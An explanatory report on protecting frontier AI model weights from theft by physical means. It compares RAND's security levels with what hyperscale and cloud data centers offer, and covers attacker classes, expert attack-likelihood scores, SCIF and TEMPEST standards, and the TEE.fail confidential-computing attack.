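# Physical security for frontier AI model weights: what protection frameworks require and what hyperscale data centers provide

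## Model weights, data centers and the attackers considered

An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's output fits the examples in its training data. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. The weights of frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their day, are therefore an obvious target for thieves, including foreign intelligence services.

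AI developers keep these weights in data centers, many of which belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud data centers at very large scale. A hyperscaler's standard service puts many customers in the same buildings, often on the same machines. Anyone deciding whether such a building is fit to hold a frontier model needs to know where the standard service falls short against state attackers, and what it would take to fix those weaknesses at a campus that draws a gigawatt of power.

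### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, makes the case for protecting the weights ahead of a developer's other secrets. Building a frontier model from scratch takes training data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs none of this, only computers to run the model and its architecture (its structure before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These figures are for models that are now old, but theft is attractive because running a model costs far less than building one.

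Theft also takes away the developer's ability to watch for misuse and close accounts, which it has when it serves the model over the internet. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group working on defenses against top-priority state attacks, adds that whoever holds the stolen copy can remove its safety training. The developer can't make the weights secret again, because the thief can keep copying them. By RAND's count, developers have already lost control of the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably of a second.

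*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, points out that a stolen training method helps only an actor with the computers, data and engineers to use it, while a frontier weight file confers "immediate, deployable capability". The method may be worth more in the long run, because it can improve every later model. But physical security cannot stop an employee from leaving with a method in their head. It can do more to protect weights, which run to terabytes and which a developer can confine to a few guarded places. Weights also need physical security alongside network security, because several terabytes are conspicuous on a monitored network but fit on a drive the size of a wallet.

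### Where the copies are

RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model. During training, the weights change constantly and the system saves snapshots called checkpoints. Researchers then load the trained model to study it and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose). The developer's own staff use it internally. The public uses it through an API, which passes requests to the model and returns its answers without handing over the weights. Lastly, a separate organization may run the model on its own premises. A busy public service needs many working copies at once, so the number of machines holding the weights rises with the number of users.

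Other copies exist because nobody deleted them. RAND lists backups, checkpoints left over from training, and temporary copies that researchers made and forgot. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centers. Inspecting one building therefore can't establish that a model's weights are secure, because its guards and locks protect only the copies inside, and a thief will prefer a copy that is poorly protected.

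### From the fence to the rack

A large AI campus has an outer fence and a gate where guards check people and vehicles. Inside the fence, electrical equipment, backup generators and sometimes a gas power station supply the computers with power, and long rows of chillers expel their heat. The buildings come next, with their entrances, loading docks, workshops and electrical rooms. The data halls are the innermost area and hold the computers in tall metal cabinets called racks.

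Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a widely used Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs, the specialized processors that train and run AI models. The rack is a little over two meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the equipment. This cooling complicates security in two ways. Pipes as well as cables have to pass through the walls of the data hall, and crews have to maintain them. The chillers outside are also so large that anyone with satellite images can find the site, so operators cannot rely on secrecy as a defense.

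Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which covers 875 acres, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts and costs about $32 billion. About 3,000 workers were on the site in July 2025.

Many people have a legitimate reason to enter a hyperscale data center. Guards patrol it, and technicians handle the machines directly when they swap failed parts. Outside contractors service the power and cooling, equipment vendors send engineers, and cleaners go nearly everywhere. RAND warns that a visitor's job need not involve the sensitive system for the visitor to pose a threat, because access to the room is enough. Construction crews are the hardest group to screen. Epoch AI notes that they number in the thousands and work for several firms. On a campus that opens in stages, they may be building one hall while models are already running in the next.

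### Who shares the building

Cloud computing means using someone else's computers over the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026) describes it as a way for AI developers to access both models and computing remotely. The contract determines what a customer shares with other customers, and the terms for these arrangements are ambiguous enough that they need to be defined first.

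A multi-tenant facility serves many customers with the same buildings and staff, and often the same machines. Shared machines are the default at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*, several accounts may run on one physical server, where software keeps them apart. A customer can pay for a dedicated server that runs no other account's work, but it stays in the shared building and the same technicians maintain it. With a Dedicated Instance, the customer can neither see nor choose where the server is. The European edition of *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* notes that a storage volume attached to a dedicated machine through Amazon's EBS service does not itself run on single-tenant hardware, so a developer who kept model weights on such a volume would still be storing them on shared equipment. AWS's *Host and Instance Features* lists two more options,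 Dedicated Hosts and bare metal, which also reserve a server rather than a separate room.

A customer can also buy a separate room, which the provider walls or cages off from the rest of the hall. Other customers' equipment stays outside, but all customers still share the gate, the loading dock, the power plant and usually the guards.

A single-tenant facility is a building or campus whose computing serves one customer, whoever owns it. The customer and the owner are often different companies. For example, the Abilene campus serves OpenAI, but a separate company, Crusoe, is developing it. Even with no other customers on site, the people who run the building may work for another company.

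According to IEEE's *Data Centers*, colocation tenants rent floor space, power and network connections from an operator that runs the building, but they bring and control their own servers. A tenant can therefore have more control over its machines than a cloud customer with a dedicated server, and still share a corridor with competitors.

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* uses "hyperscale" for facilities large enough to fill whole buildings or groups of buildings. The term does not specify the number of customers, so one hyperscale campus may serve thousands and another only one.

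### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class sets a rough upper limit on the capability of a single operation, so an OC4 operation is roughly no more capable than the team in the OC4 row below. Each class also includes everything the classes beneath it can do. RAND matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the defended system. The last column keeps RAND's verbs because they make weaker claims at the highest levels.

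| Attacker class | People | Time and budget | Starting position | A system at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 "can likely thwart" these |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 "can likely thwart most" of these |
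| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources and less expertise | Several months, up to $1 million for the outside group | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | SL3 "can likely thwart" these |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in fields such as hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 "can likely thwart most" of these |
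| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people across such fields, years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades, plus the same state resources | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these |

"State-level" protection can thus mean either SL4 or SL5, which address very different threats. SL4 is meant to withstand a state's standard operations, and each of the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of these a year. SL5 is meant to withstand the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority, with a hundred times the budget. A developer might reasonably aim for SL4 if its model is one of many targets on an agency's list, but SL4 is not meant to protect a model near the top of that list.

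RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but split over the upper two. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. It also published a benchmark of controls for each level, but said these benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

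It is less clear who counts as an OC3 insider in a rented building. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, and RAND's examples are a disgruntled employee and a senior member of the developer's research team. A hyperscaler's technician has legitimate access to the server but works for a different company, and sources differ on whether the technician counts as an insider. The label matters less against a state, because OC4 teams include people who recruit and place agents, and the technician may be part of the state's operation.

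In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes unchanged. They kept the same scale for weights but renamed its levels from SL1–SL5 to WSL1–WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel set for research methods.

### SCIFs, ICD 705 and TEMPEST

RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for sensitive compartmented information, its most closely held intelligence.

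A SCIF, or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, is a place the government has accredited for handling such intelligence. It can range from part of a room to an entire installation, according to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency.

Intelligence directive ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010), requires SCIFs to have uniform physical and technical security and to be accredited before use, although the head of an intelligence agency may grant a waiver for a documented need. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) contains the building rules and covers walls, doors, ducts, alarms, soundproofing and portable electronics.

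NIST's glossary entry *TEMPEST* defines the term as the study and control of unintended emissions from electronic equipment that give away information. These emissions may be electromagnetic, electrical or acoustic. According to RAND, many experts think they leak information too slowly for an attacker to steal a whole set of weights, but they can reveal the key that decrypts the weights.

A company that holds no government secrets can build to the ICD 705 specifications, but its building is not a SCIF unless a government official accredits it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions buyers that manufacturers' claims to build to SCIF standards may be inaccurate.

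### Theft, sabotage and seizure

Theft of weights means obtaining a copy, which the owner may never notice. Sabotage means damaging or corrupting the model, its training data or the machines and power it depends on, and doesn't require a copy. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow as rival countries' models become equally capable, since a state would then gain little by stealing another model but might gain a lot by delaying a competitor. She adds that covert sabotage could be gradual and very hard to detect. Seizure means taking control of the facility by force, after which the attacker can copy the weights, use the machines or wreck them. RAND reports that armed soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the military's orders on the day of the 2021 coup.

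RAND designed its security levels to protect model weights from theft. Its 38 routes of attack include armed break-in and military takeover, but as ways of reaching the weights. The study does not cover protecting a model's integrity or keeping it available. It mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign government working in secret, and RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to secure weights in countries whose own intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

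Defenses against theft and sabotage can conflict. A system that erases the weights when intruders break through the door prevents theft, but it also helps a saboteur who wants to take the service offline. Meeting SL5 in full would not guarantee that a facility could keep running under attack.

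## How physical access leads to stolen weights

A thief who reaches a machine that holds model weights still has to get a usable copy. The weights may be encrypted, and the thief may have only a few minutes. Most physical attacks are therefore one step in a longer operation. RAND counts a physical attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if the attacker also needs other methods.

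Encryption alone does not stop someone with physical access to the equipment. RAND notes that an intruder can plant something that collects a password, or the data itself, the next time a legitimate user logs in. Almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly recorded US data breaches had a physical element. That figure covers organizations of every kind, and RAND cautions that its source may define "physical" differently.

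### Reaching a machine

Direct access means getting to the server by breaking in, impersonating someone or holding a job that allows entry. The attacker can then remove hardware or tamper with it so that it leaks data later. RAND cites a gang who posed as overnight janitors at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui and installed devices that record typing, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The controls against direct access are successive locked doors and checkpoints, escorts for visitors, and two-person integrity, a rule that nobody may be alone with protected equipment. Operators also have to destroy old drives on site, because a discarded drive gives a thief the same access with much less risk.

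An attacker who can't enter the building may still be able to get a device inside. Staff who find a USB drive tend to plug it in to see whose it is, which runs the attacker's software on a computer inside. In 2008, malware spread through the US Department of Defense from a USB device that someone had found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. The infection led to the creation of US Cyber Command. Operators can tell staff not to plug in unknown devices, but RAND considers it more reliable to configure the computers to refuse them. Regular searches for unauthorized equipment can find devices that nobody has reported.

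Attackers can also target the laptops and phones that employees take home, to hotels and through airports, where a state's officers may be able to inspect them. A stolen laptop might hold a forgotten copy of the weights, but more often it would hold credentials for the guarded system. RAND cites news reports that someone was thought to have copied the contents of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, on an official trip to China in 2007. Data center security can't prevent this kind of theft, so the developer has to keep weights off portable machines and limit what a laptop can do from outside. Encrypting the laptop's drive helps, though RAND warns that capable attackers can sometimes get around it.

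### Locks, cameras and walls

Digital locks, alarms and security cameras run on software, so an attacker can hack them like any other computer system. The attacker can then get past the doors without force, or learn what the guards can and can't see. Activists who hacked the camera company Verkada obtained live feeds and archived video from its customers' premises and, in some cases, access to the customers' internal networks. Sites can protect against this with barriers that don't depend on the same software, such as guards who check faces and patrols that would notice an open door.

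Intruders can also get past electronic security by force. The hosting company C I Host advertised its Chicago colocation site as having round-the-clock cameras, card readers, biometric locks, double-locking entrances and surveillance of the perimeter and roof. *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* (Goodin, 2007) reports that on October 2, 2007, at least two masked intruders cut through a reinforced wall there with a power saw, beat the night manager and left with at least 20 servers. According to police reports and former customers, there had been at least four burglaries and robberies at the site since August 2005.

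ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead* adds that the robbers held the manager, the only person on the night shift, for two hours. Evidently no alarm brought help in that time. The robbers may also have had inside knowledge. A lawyer for C I Host, quoted in *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007), thought they were probably familiar with the building's layout and the company's operations.

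According to Goodin, C I Host took several days to admit the robbery to customers, and support staff told at least two of them that a faulty router had taken their servers offline. A developer with weights or keys on those servers would have lost days it could have used to revoke the stolen credentials.

The C I Host robbery shows that a facility can have an impressive list of controls and still have a weak wall and nobody to respond when someone comes through it. The case can't show how a hyperscaler's campus would hold up, because C I Host was a small company and the robbery is almost twenty years old. ITBusiness.ca also calls attacks of this kind rare.

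### Protected hardware and leaked signals

Some equipment stores secrets in chips designed to withstand physical attack. A hardware security module, for example, stores encryption keys and uses them without releasing them. An attacker who defeats its protection may obtain the key to every encrypted copy of the weights. RAND considers such an attack difficult and thinks the skill is probably limited to large organizations that carry out physical attacks at scale, but it judges that capable states could do it. The defenses are tamper-resistant, tamper-evident hardware and inspections frequent enough that an attacker can't work on a device undisturbed.

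An attacker can eavesdrop with hidden microphones, hidden cameras or cable taps. If the developer moves weights over an unencrypted link, a tap could capture the whole file. Otherwise, the attacker might still pick up passwords, or conversations that would help them recruit or blackmail an employee. Encryption protects data on the links, protected routes make the cables harder to reach, and searches can find hidden microphones.

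Attacks that use emissions, the leaks that TEMPEST covers, are harder to notice because the attacker may not need to place anything inside the room. The attacker is usually after a key or a password. RAND describes how the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below Egypt's embassy. The equipment has become cheaper since then. In one academic demonstration, researchers used $3,000 worth of it to recover decryption keys from outside a room. RAND expects AI chips to be more vulnerable than older kinds of processor because the technology is newer. Shielded rooms and racks, filtered power lines and distance from the fence all weaken the signal that reaches an attacker.

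### How likely the experts thought each attack was

RAND asked its experts how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation. They scored the likelihood from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The attacker classes run from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
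|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planted portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defeat of electronic locks and cameras | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Emissions and other side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

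RAND also scores armed break-in and military takeover, which call for a different kind of defense.

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 protections. At SL1, the main copies of the weights already sit in an ordinary cloud provider's guarded data center, but other copies may be elsewhere. But when an attack targets a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the victim has that defense. A site built to SL4 should do better than the table suggests, but RAND offers no scores for such a site.

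The scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to act. An attack that a state could easily carry out may score low because the consequences of getting caught would be too severe. The OC3 column covers both criminal gangs and insiders, and each score is for whichever is best placed to carry out the attack. The direct access score of 3 could therefore reflect a disgruntled employee with a badge.

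A low score is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, the lower end of a score of 2, ten independent attempts would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the victim, but the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

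The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely over physical access, eavesdropping, emissions, supply chains and human spies. RAND names emissions and other side channels as one of the two methods that divided them most. The experts also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers, so the right-hand columns, which matter most for a frontier model, are the least certain. The numbers are RAND's rounded estimates of where opinion centered, not calculated averages.

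This uncertainty affects what a facility has to build. RAND generally assigns a defense to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it counters. OC4 attackers score 2 for emissions, just above that threshold, so the case for starting on shielding at SL4 rather than SL5 depends on a close judgment about a disputed method.

RAND gives bribery a 4 for both OC3 and OC4, and a 5 for OC5. By those scores, a state trying to get at a server would do better to bribe someone who already has access than to open protected chips or measure signals through a wall. Even strong locks do little to stop a technician authorized to open them, whether the technician works for the developer or the cloud provider.

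### A terabyte and a key

The size of a frontier model determines which controls protect its weights. A model with two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte, when each parameter is stored at 4 bits, and so fits on a pocket drive. RAND recommends assuming 4 bits even if the developer uses more, because a thief could copy a compressed version that still performs well.

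Suppose an attacker can extract data only through a leak of 1,000 bits per second, for example from electromagnetic emissions. At that rate, a 1-terabyte weight file would take about 250 years to extract, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

The rate of 1,000 bits per second is only an illustration, but the conclusion would hold at much higher or lower rates. RAND warns that part of a model may be enough to be dangerous and suggests treating its effective size as at least ten times smaller. Leaking a tenth of the model would still take 25 years, and leaking the full terabyte in a month would require about 3 million bits per second. Noise might force the attacker to measure the same key thousands of times, but stealing the key would still take only an hour or so.

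Rules against bringing in phones, drives and other electronics therefore protect the weights, while shielding mainly protects the keys. A thief needs both the encrypted file and its key. Both controls have to keep working for years, because a thief with an encrypted copy can wait that long for the key, and re-encrypting the developer's own copies with a new key doesn't protect the stolen one.

RAND uses the same arithmetic for defense. It suggests that researchers who need to run arbitrary code on the weights should work on a machine that limits how much data can leave, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, about 900 bits per second, roughly 3.5 gigabytes could leave in a year, well under 1 percent of the example model.

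Model weights are hard to steal partly because the files are so large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that research ideas lack this "size defense," and that an overheard phone call can be enough to give one away. A microphone hidden in a meeting room could also pick up an idea for training the next model. A developer that bans electronics only in its data halls therefore protects its weights but leaves its research plans exposed.

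### What encryption in use leaves open

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the data during that work. The processor keeps the customer's work in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever it writes to the server's memory. Before sending any secrets, the customer can ask the hardware for a signed statement that the protections are in place, a step called attestation. In principle, a developer could then run a model on a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider read the weights.

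The guarantee that commercial products offer does not cover physical attacks, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out. That document is the first draft of a standard for protection at RAND's highest security level.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, which describes an attack on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. By observing the encrypted traffic there, the team recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older generation of memory, according to SecurityWeek. The new attack worked even with one of AMD's newer defenses, which limits access to encrypted memory, switched on.

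The problem extends to the GPUs that run AI models. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the protected environment of the server's main processor, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers used this dependence to break the GPU's attestation. A developer could therefore receive a valid-looking assurance from a machine that was not protecting the developer's weights.

In work presented in 2026, the researchers said their equipment cost under $1,000 and that hobbyists could assemble it from secondhand parts. An OC1 attacker has a budget of $1,000, yet in 2024 RAND gave every attacker class below OC4 the lowest score for penetrating protected hardware. The comparison is imperfect because the price excludes getting to the server, and server memory is an easier target than a hardware security module. But for someone already in the data hall, such as a bribed technician, RAND's score now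 looks too low.

The chipmakers did not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position on such attacks unchanged. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory.

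Confidential computing is still worth having because it can keep out a remote administrator or a remote intruder who has taken over the server's software. But it can't replace control over physical access to the server, so a customer who buys it to avoid trusting the provider's technicians still depends on the provider's guards, locks and escorts.

Better hardware could reduce that dependence. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that isolate their own memory without relying on the main processor, encrypt the data that passes between them, and resist tampering where data is unencrypted during computation. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell generation still depends on the main processor for some of these protections, and that such features take years to develop. Until such chips are deployed, data centers have to rely on building security and staff to keep people away from the memory.

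## Physical controls in RAND's five security levels

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a facility at SL4 must also meet the benchmarks for SL1, SL2 and SL3. The summary tables in RAND's 2024 study leave out details that can decide whether a rented building qualifies, such as who employs the guards. The table below lists what each level adds, based on the fuller descriptions in the study's appendix.

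| Level | Where the weights are | Guards and entry | Inspections, devices and emissions | RAND on cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Main copies in a cloud provider's data center; other copies may be elsewhere | Guards and other measures against unauthorized access | Nothing specific | A standard provider is the benchmark |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | Only authorized people enter; restricted, logged visits | Nothing specific | A standard provider satisfies the rule on guards and authorized entry |
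| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on machines that no other organization shares | Two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path; guards who do not work for the building owner | Sweeps for intruders (for example hourly) and for unauthorized devices (for example monthly); physical penetration tests | A network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, "not standard AWS" |
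| SL4 | A physically separate setup, with at least its own room in a cloud facility | People and digital systems guard every route; no individual or pair enters without further approval; paper and digital logs of every entry | No digital devices in or near the setup; fewer radios and ports; protection from simple emissions attacks; physical red-teaming | Probably not feasible with standard service, but perhaps with a "boutique" one |
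| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special tamperproof hardware | Multiple armed guards at all times; nobody alone with the system | Inspection of every device on the isolated network (for example weekly); physical removal or disabling of radios and ports; protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI | No separate statement |

The inspection intervals are examples, not fixed rules. RAND describes the measures as estimated minimum requirements, but intends them to inform a security team's judgment rather than replace it. It suggests using the benchmarks, which are not a compliance standard, to see whether an organization consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level. Sweeping for intruders every two hours would not by itself mean that a site fails SL3, though having no sweeps and a single locked door probably would. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise said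 that nobody should use their parallel levels for research methods as a compliance checklist.

RAND points out that investing more in defenses against hacking does not make up for weak physical security, because hacking and physical access can each give an attacker a separate route to the weights.

### SL1 and SL2: every copy behind the guards

At SL1, a developer keeps its main copies of the weights with a standard cloud provider and relies on that provider's guards. This is enough against amateur attackers (OC1), to whom RAND's experts gave the lowest score for direct access to servers. Other copies can be outside the guarded building, which is the weakness of SL1.

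SL2 addresses this weakness by requiring that the weights exist only on servers, so an OC2 attacker can't get a copy by stealing a researcher's laptop. It requires little change to the data center itself. RAND states that a developer using a standard cloud provider already satisfies the rule that data centers have guards and admit only authorized people. RAND doesn't say the same of the separate rule that visits be restricted and logged, so a customer should still ask how the provider handles visitors. Visitor logs can help investigators work out who was in the building, though they won't stop an intruder.

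RAND also adds office security at SL2. Cameras, alarms and guards may belong to the building, but the developer must own and manage the ID readers that control entry to its secure areas.

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. A building can therefore meet the SL2 benchmark even if a dishonest technician could walk out with a drive.

### SL3: gangs and insiders

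An OC3 attacker may be a criminal gang or an employee with a badge. SL3 requires at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints, at all hours, on every path from a public space to the machines. An intruder who follows an employee through one door or talks their way past one guard still faces another barrier. But RAND sets no construction standard for walls at this level, and two checkpoints would not have stopped the robbers who sawed through the wall of the Chicago colocation site in 2007.

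Frequent sweeps make it harder for an intruder to hide in the building until staff leave. At RAND's suggested interval for device sweeps, an unauthorized device such as a keylogger or small transmitter could go unnoticed for a month. In that time, a transmitter could send out a 1-terabyte model at ordinary mobile data speeds.

Sweeps therefore work only together with SL3's limits on how people use the weights. Authorized staff must use software that makes copying difficult, a connection that limits how much data comes out, or an isolated room. In the room they can work freely, but no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would let at most 50 people use such a room and at most 20 make full copies of the weights.

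Those limits do more than locks to protect against an insider who has permission to enter. RAND also calls for the developer to run background checks on all its employees and to extensively screen those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. A cloud provider's technicians fall under a separate rule, which requires any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material to have security commensurate with the developer's. A developer that screens its researchers twice a year would therefore need evidence that the provider takes similar care over the technicians who replace failed drives.

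SL3 also introduces independent security layers. RAND calls for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it should remain secure even when attackers have completely defeated all the others. Two locked doors that depend on the same badge server would not count as two layers, because an attacker who hacked the server could open both.

Standard cloud service is not sufficient at SL3, one level below the defenses meant to stop state attackers. The most obvious problem is that customers often share machines. A customer can fix this by paying for dedicated servers, as long as the attached storage is also dedicated. RAND also calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data and gives the example of GovCloud, which AWS runs separately for US government and other regulated work. RAND's wording does not require the network to have only one customer.

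The rule about guards is harder to apply in a hyperscaler's own data center, where the cloud provider owns the building. RAND wants the developer or a "high-end professional security service" to handle physical security, "as opposed to" the building owner. Read literally, the rule excludes a site where the provider runs security, however good its guards are. RAND may have had an ordinary commercial landlord in mind, and a hyperscaler could argue that its security force counts as a high-end professional service. A developer claiming SL3 in such a building should say which reading it uses.

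### SL4: a separate room and a harder recruitment problem

RAND's experts thought an OC4 operation would probably succeed in bribing someone at an ordinary technology company. At SL4, people and digital systems must guard every route to the weights so that neither one person nor two people together can get in without further approval or validation. A state that has recruited two technicians would still have to recruit or deceive whoever approves their entry. The SL4 rule covers only entry, and SL5 adds a requirement that people stay together once inside.

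The weights also have to be in what RAND calls a protected setup, which is physically separate from everything else and has only a few defined connections to the outside. It can be as small as one server or as large as a whole data center, in which case the restrictions apply to traffic with the rest of the world, including the developer's own offices. This flexibility suits a single-tenant campus. In a multi-tenant facility, the developer needs at least a separate room for its hardware, because RAND considers any cloud arrangement without one insufficiently secure.

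The separate room keeps other customers' equipment away from the machines that hold the weights and provides some protection against emissions attacks. RAND asks that the machines be kept out of view of windows and away from thin walls shared with an untrusted space. It requires full SCIF-style shielding only at SL5. Nobody may bring laptops, phones or USB sticks into or near the setup, and the developer should take all feasible steps to reduce the machines' own means of communication. RAND suggests, for example, removing cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and antennas, and removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, so that an intruder who reaches a server has fewer ways to connect to it.

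Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set stricter physical rules for protecting research methods at level 4. They call for radio-blocking enclosures around sensitive systems such as training clusters, tamper sensors on server racks, intrusion detection at the perimeter, and searches of people leaving secure workspaces. RAND's SL4 benchmark for weights lists none of these measures. A developer that wants level 4 protection for both its weights and its research methods would have to meet the stricter rules wherever it keeps the two together.

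SL4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the protected setup, such as low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests a yearly limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights, but says the right threshold needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At about four bytes of text per token, the setup could send out roughly 400 tokens per second in total, enough for a small group of simultaneous users but not for a public service.

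If a developer divided its service among 20 small setups, each with its own 5 percent allowance, together they could send out as much data in a year as the full model contains. RAND's suggested limit is therefore much easier to apply to a research cluster than to a campus serving the public.

### What SL4 means for cloud customers

RAND suspects that SL4 isolation "is not feasible with standard service from cloud providers", but says a "more boutique service" might achieve it. This is a judgment rather than a finding from inspecting providers, and RAND doesn't define "boutique". Judging by the benchmark, a provider would at minimum have to offer a separate room, restrict the network connections, and let the customer set the rules for who enters and what they carry.

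Maintenance may be the hardest part to arrange. SL4 includes a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected setup. RAND does not say whether a cloud provider's employees count as third parties. If they do, the provider can own the building and supply its power, but the developer's own staff have to repair the servers. If they don't, they presumably have to meet the same standards as the developer's staff. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends a program comparable to the one the US government uses to judge the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons.

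Even a boutique service could not have met the whole SL4 benchmark in 2024. The benchmark includes confidential computing "when available" and requires it to withstand physical attacks, but RAND notes that the GPU products of the time did not. The TEE.fail attack of 2025 showed that confidential computing was still vulnerable to physical attacks.

SL4 calls for controls comparable to FedRAMP High, a demanding set of requirements in the US government's program for assessing cloud services, but the developer doesn't need the certification. SL4 also has many other requirements, so a provider's FedRAMP status doesn't show that a customer has a separate room or that its servers have no working USB ports.

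### SL5: nobody alone with the machines

The experts judge an OC5 operation even more likely to succeed through bribery, and very likely to defeat electronic locks and cameras. RAND therefore calls for multiple armed guards at all times and bars anyone, however senior, from interacting with the system unless other trusted, authorized people are present. A single recruited employee would then have to tamper with a machine in front of a colleague. The guards could also offer some resistance to armed intruders, although RAND does not specify how large an attack they should be able to hold off.

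Inspections are much more thorough at SL5. Staff check every device on the isolated network for drill holes, hidden electronics and replaced cables. RAND suggests doing this weekly, which would give an implant less time to work than the monthly sweeps at SL3. On a campus with thousands of racks, weekly inspections would occupy a large team full-time and give more people a reason to touch the equipment. At SL4, staff can disable some radios and ports by changing a setting, but at SL5 they must physically remove or disable them so that malicious software can't turn them back on.

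The requirement for protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI covers any system that contains or has access to the weights. RAND refers developers to the ICD 705 technical specifications and advises them to consult government bodies for the full requirements, but developers do not need government accreditation.

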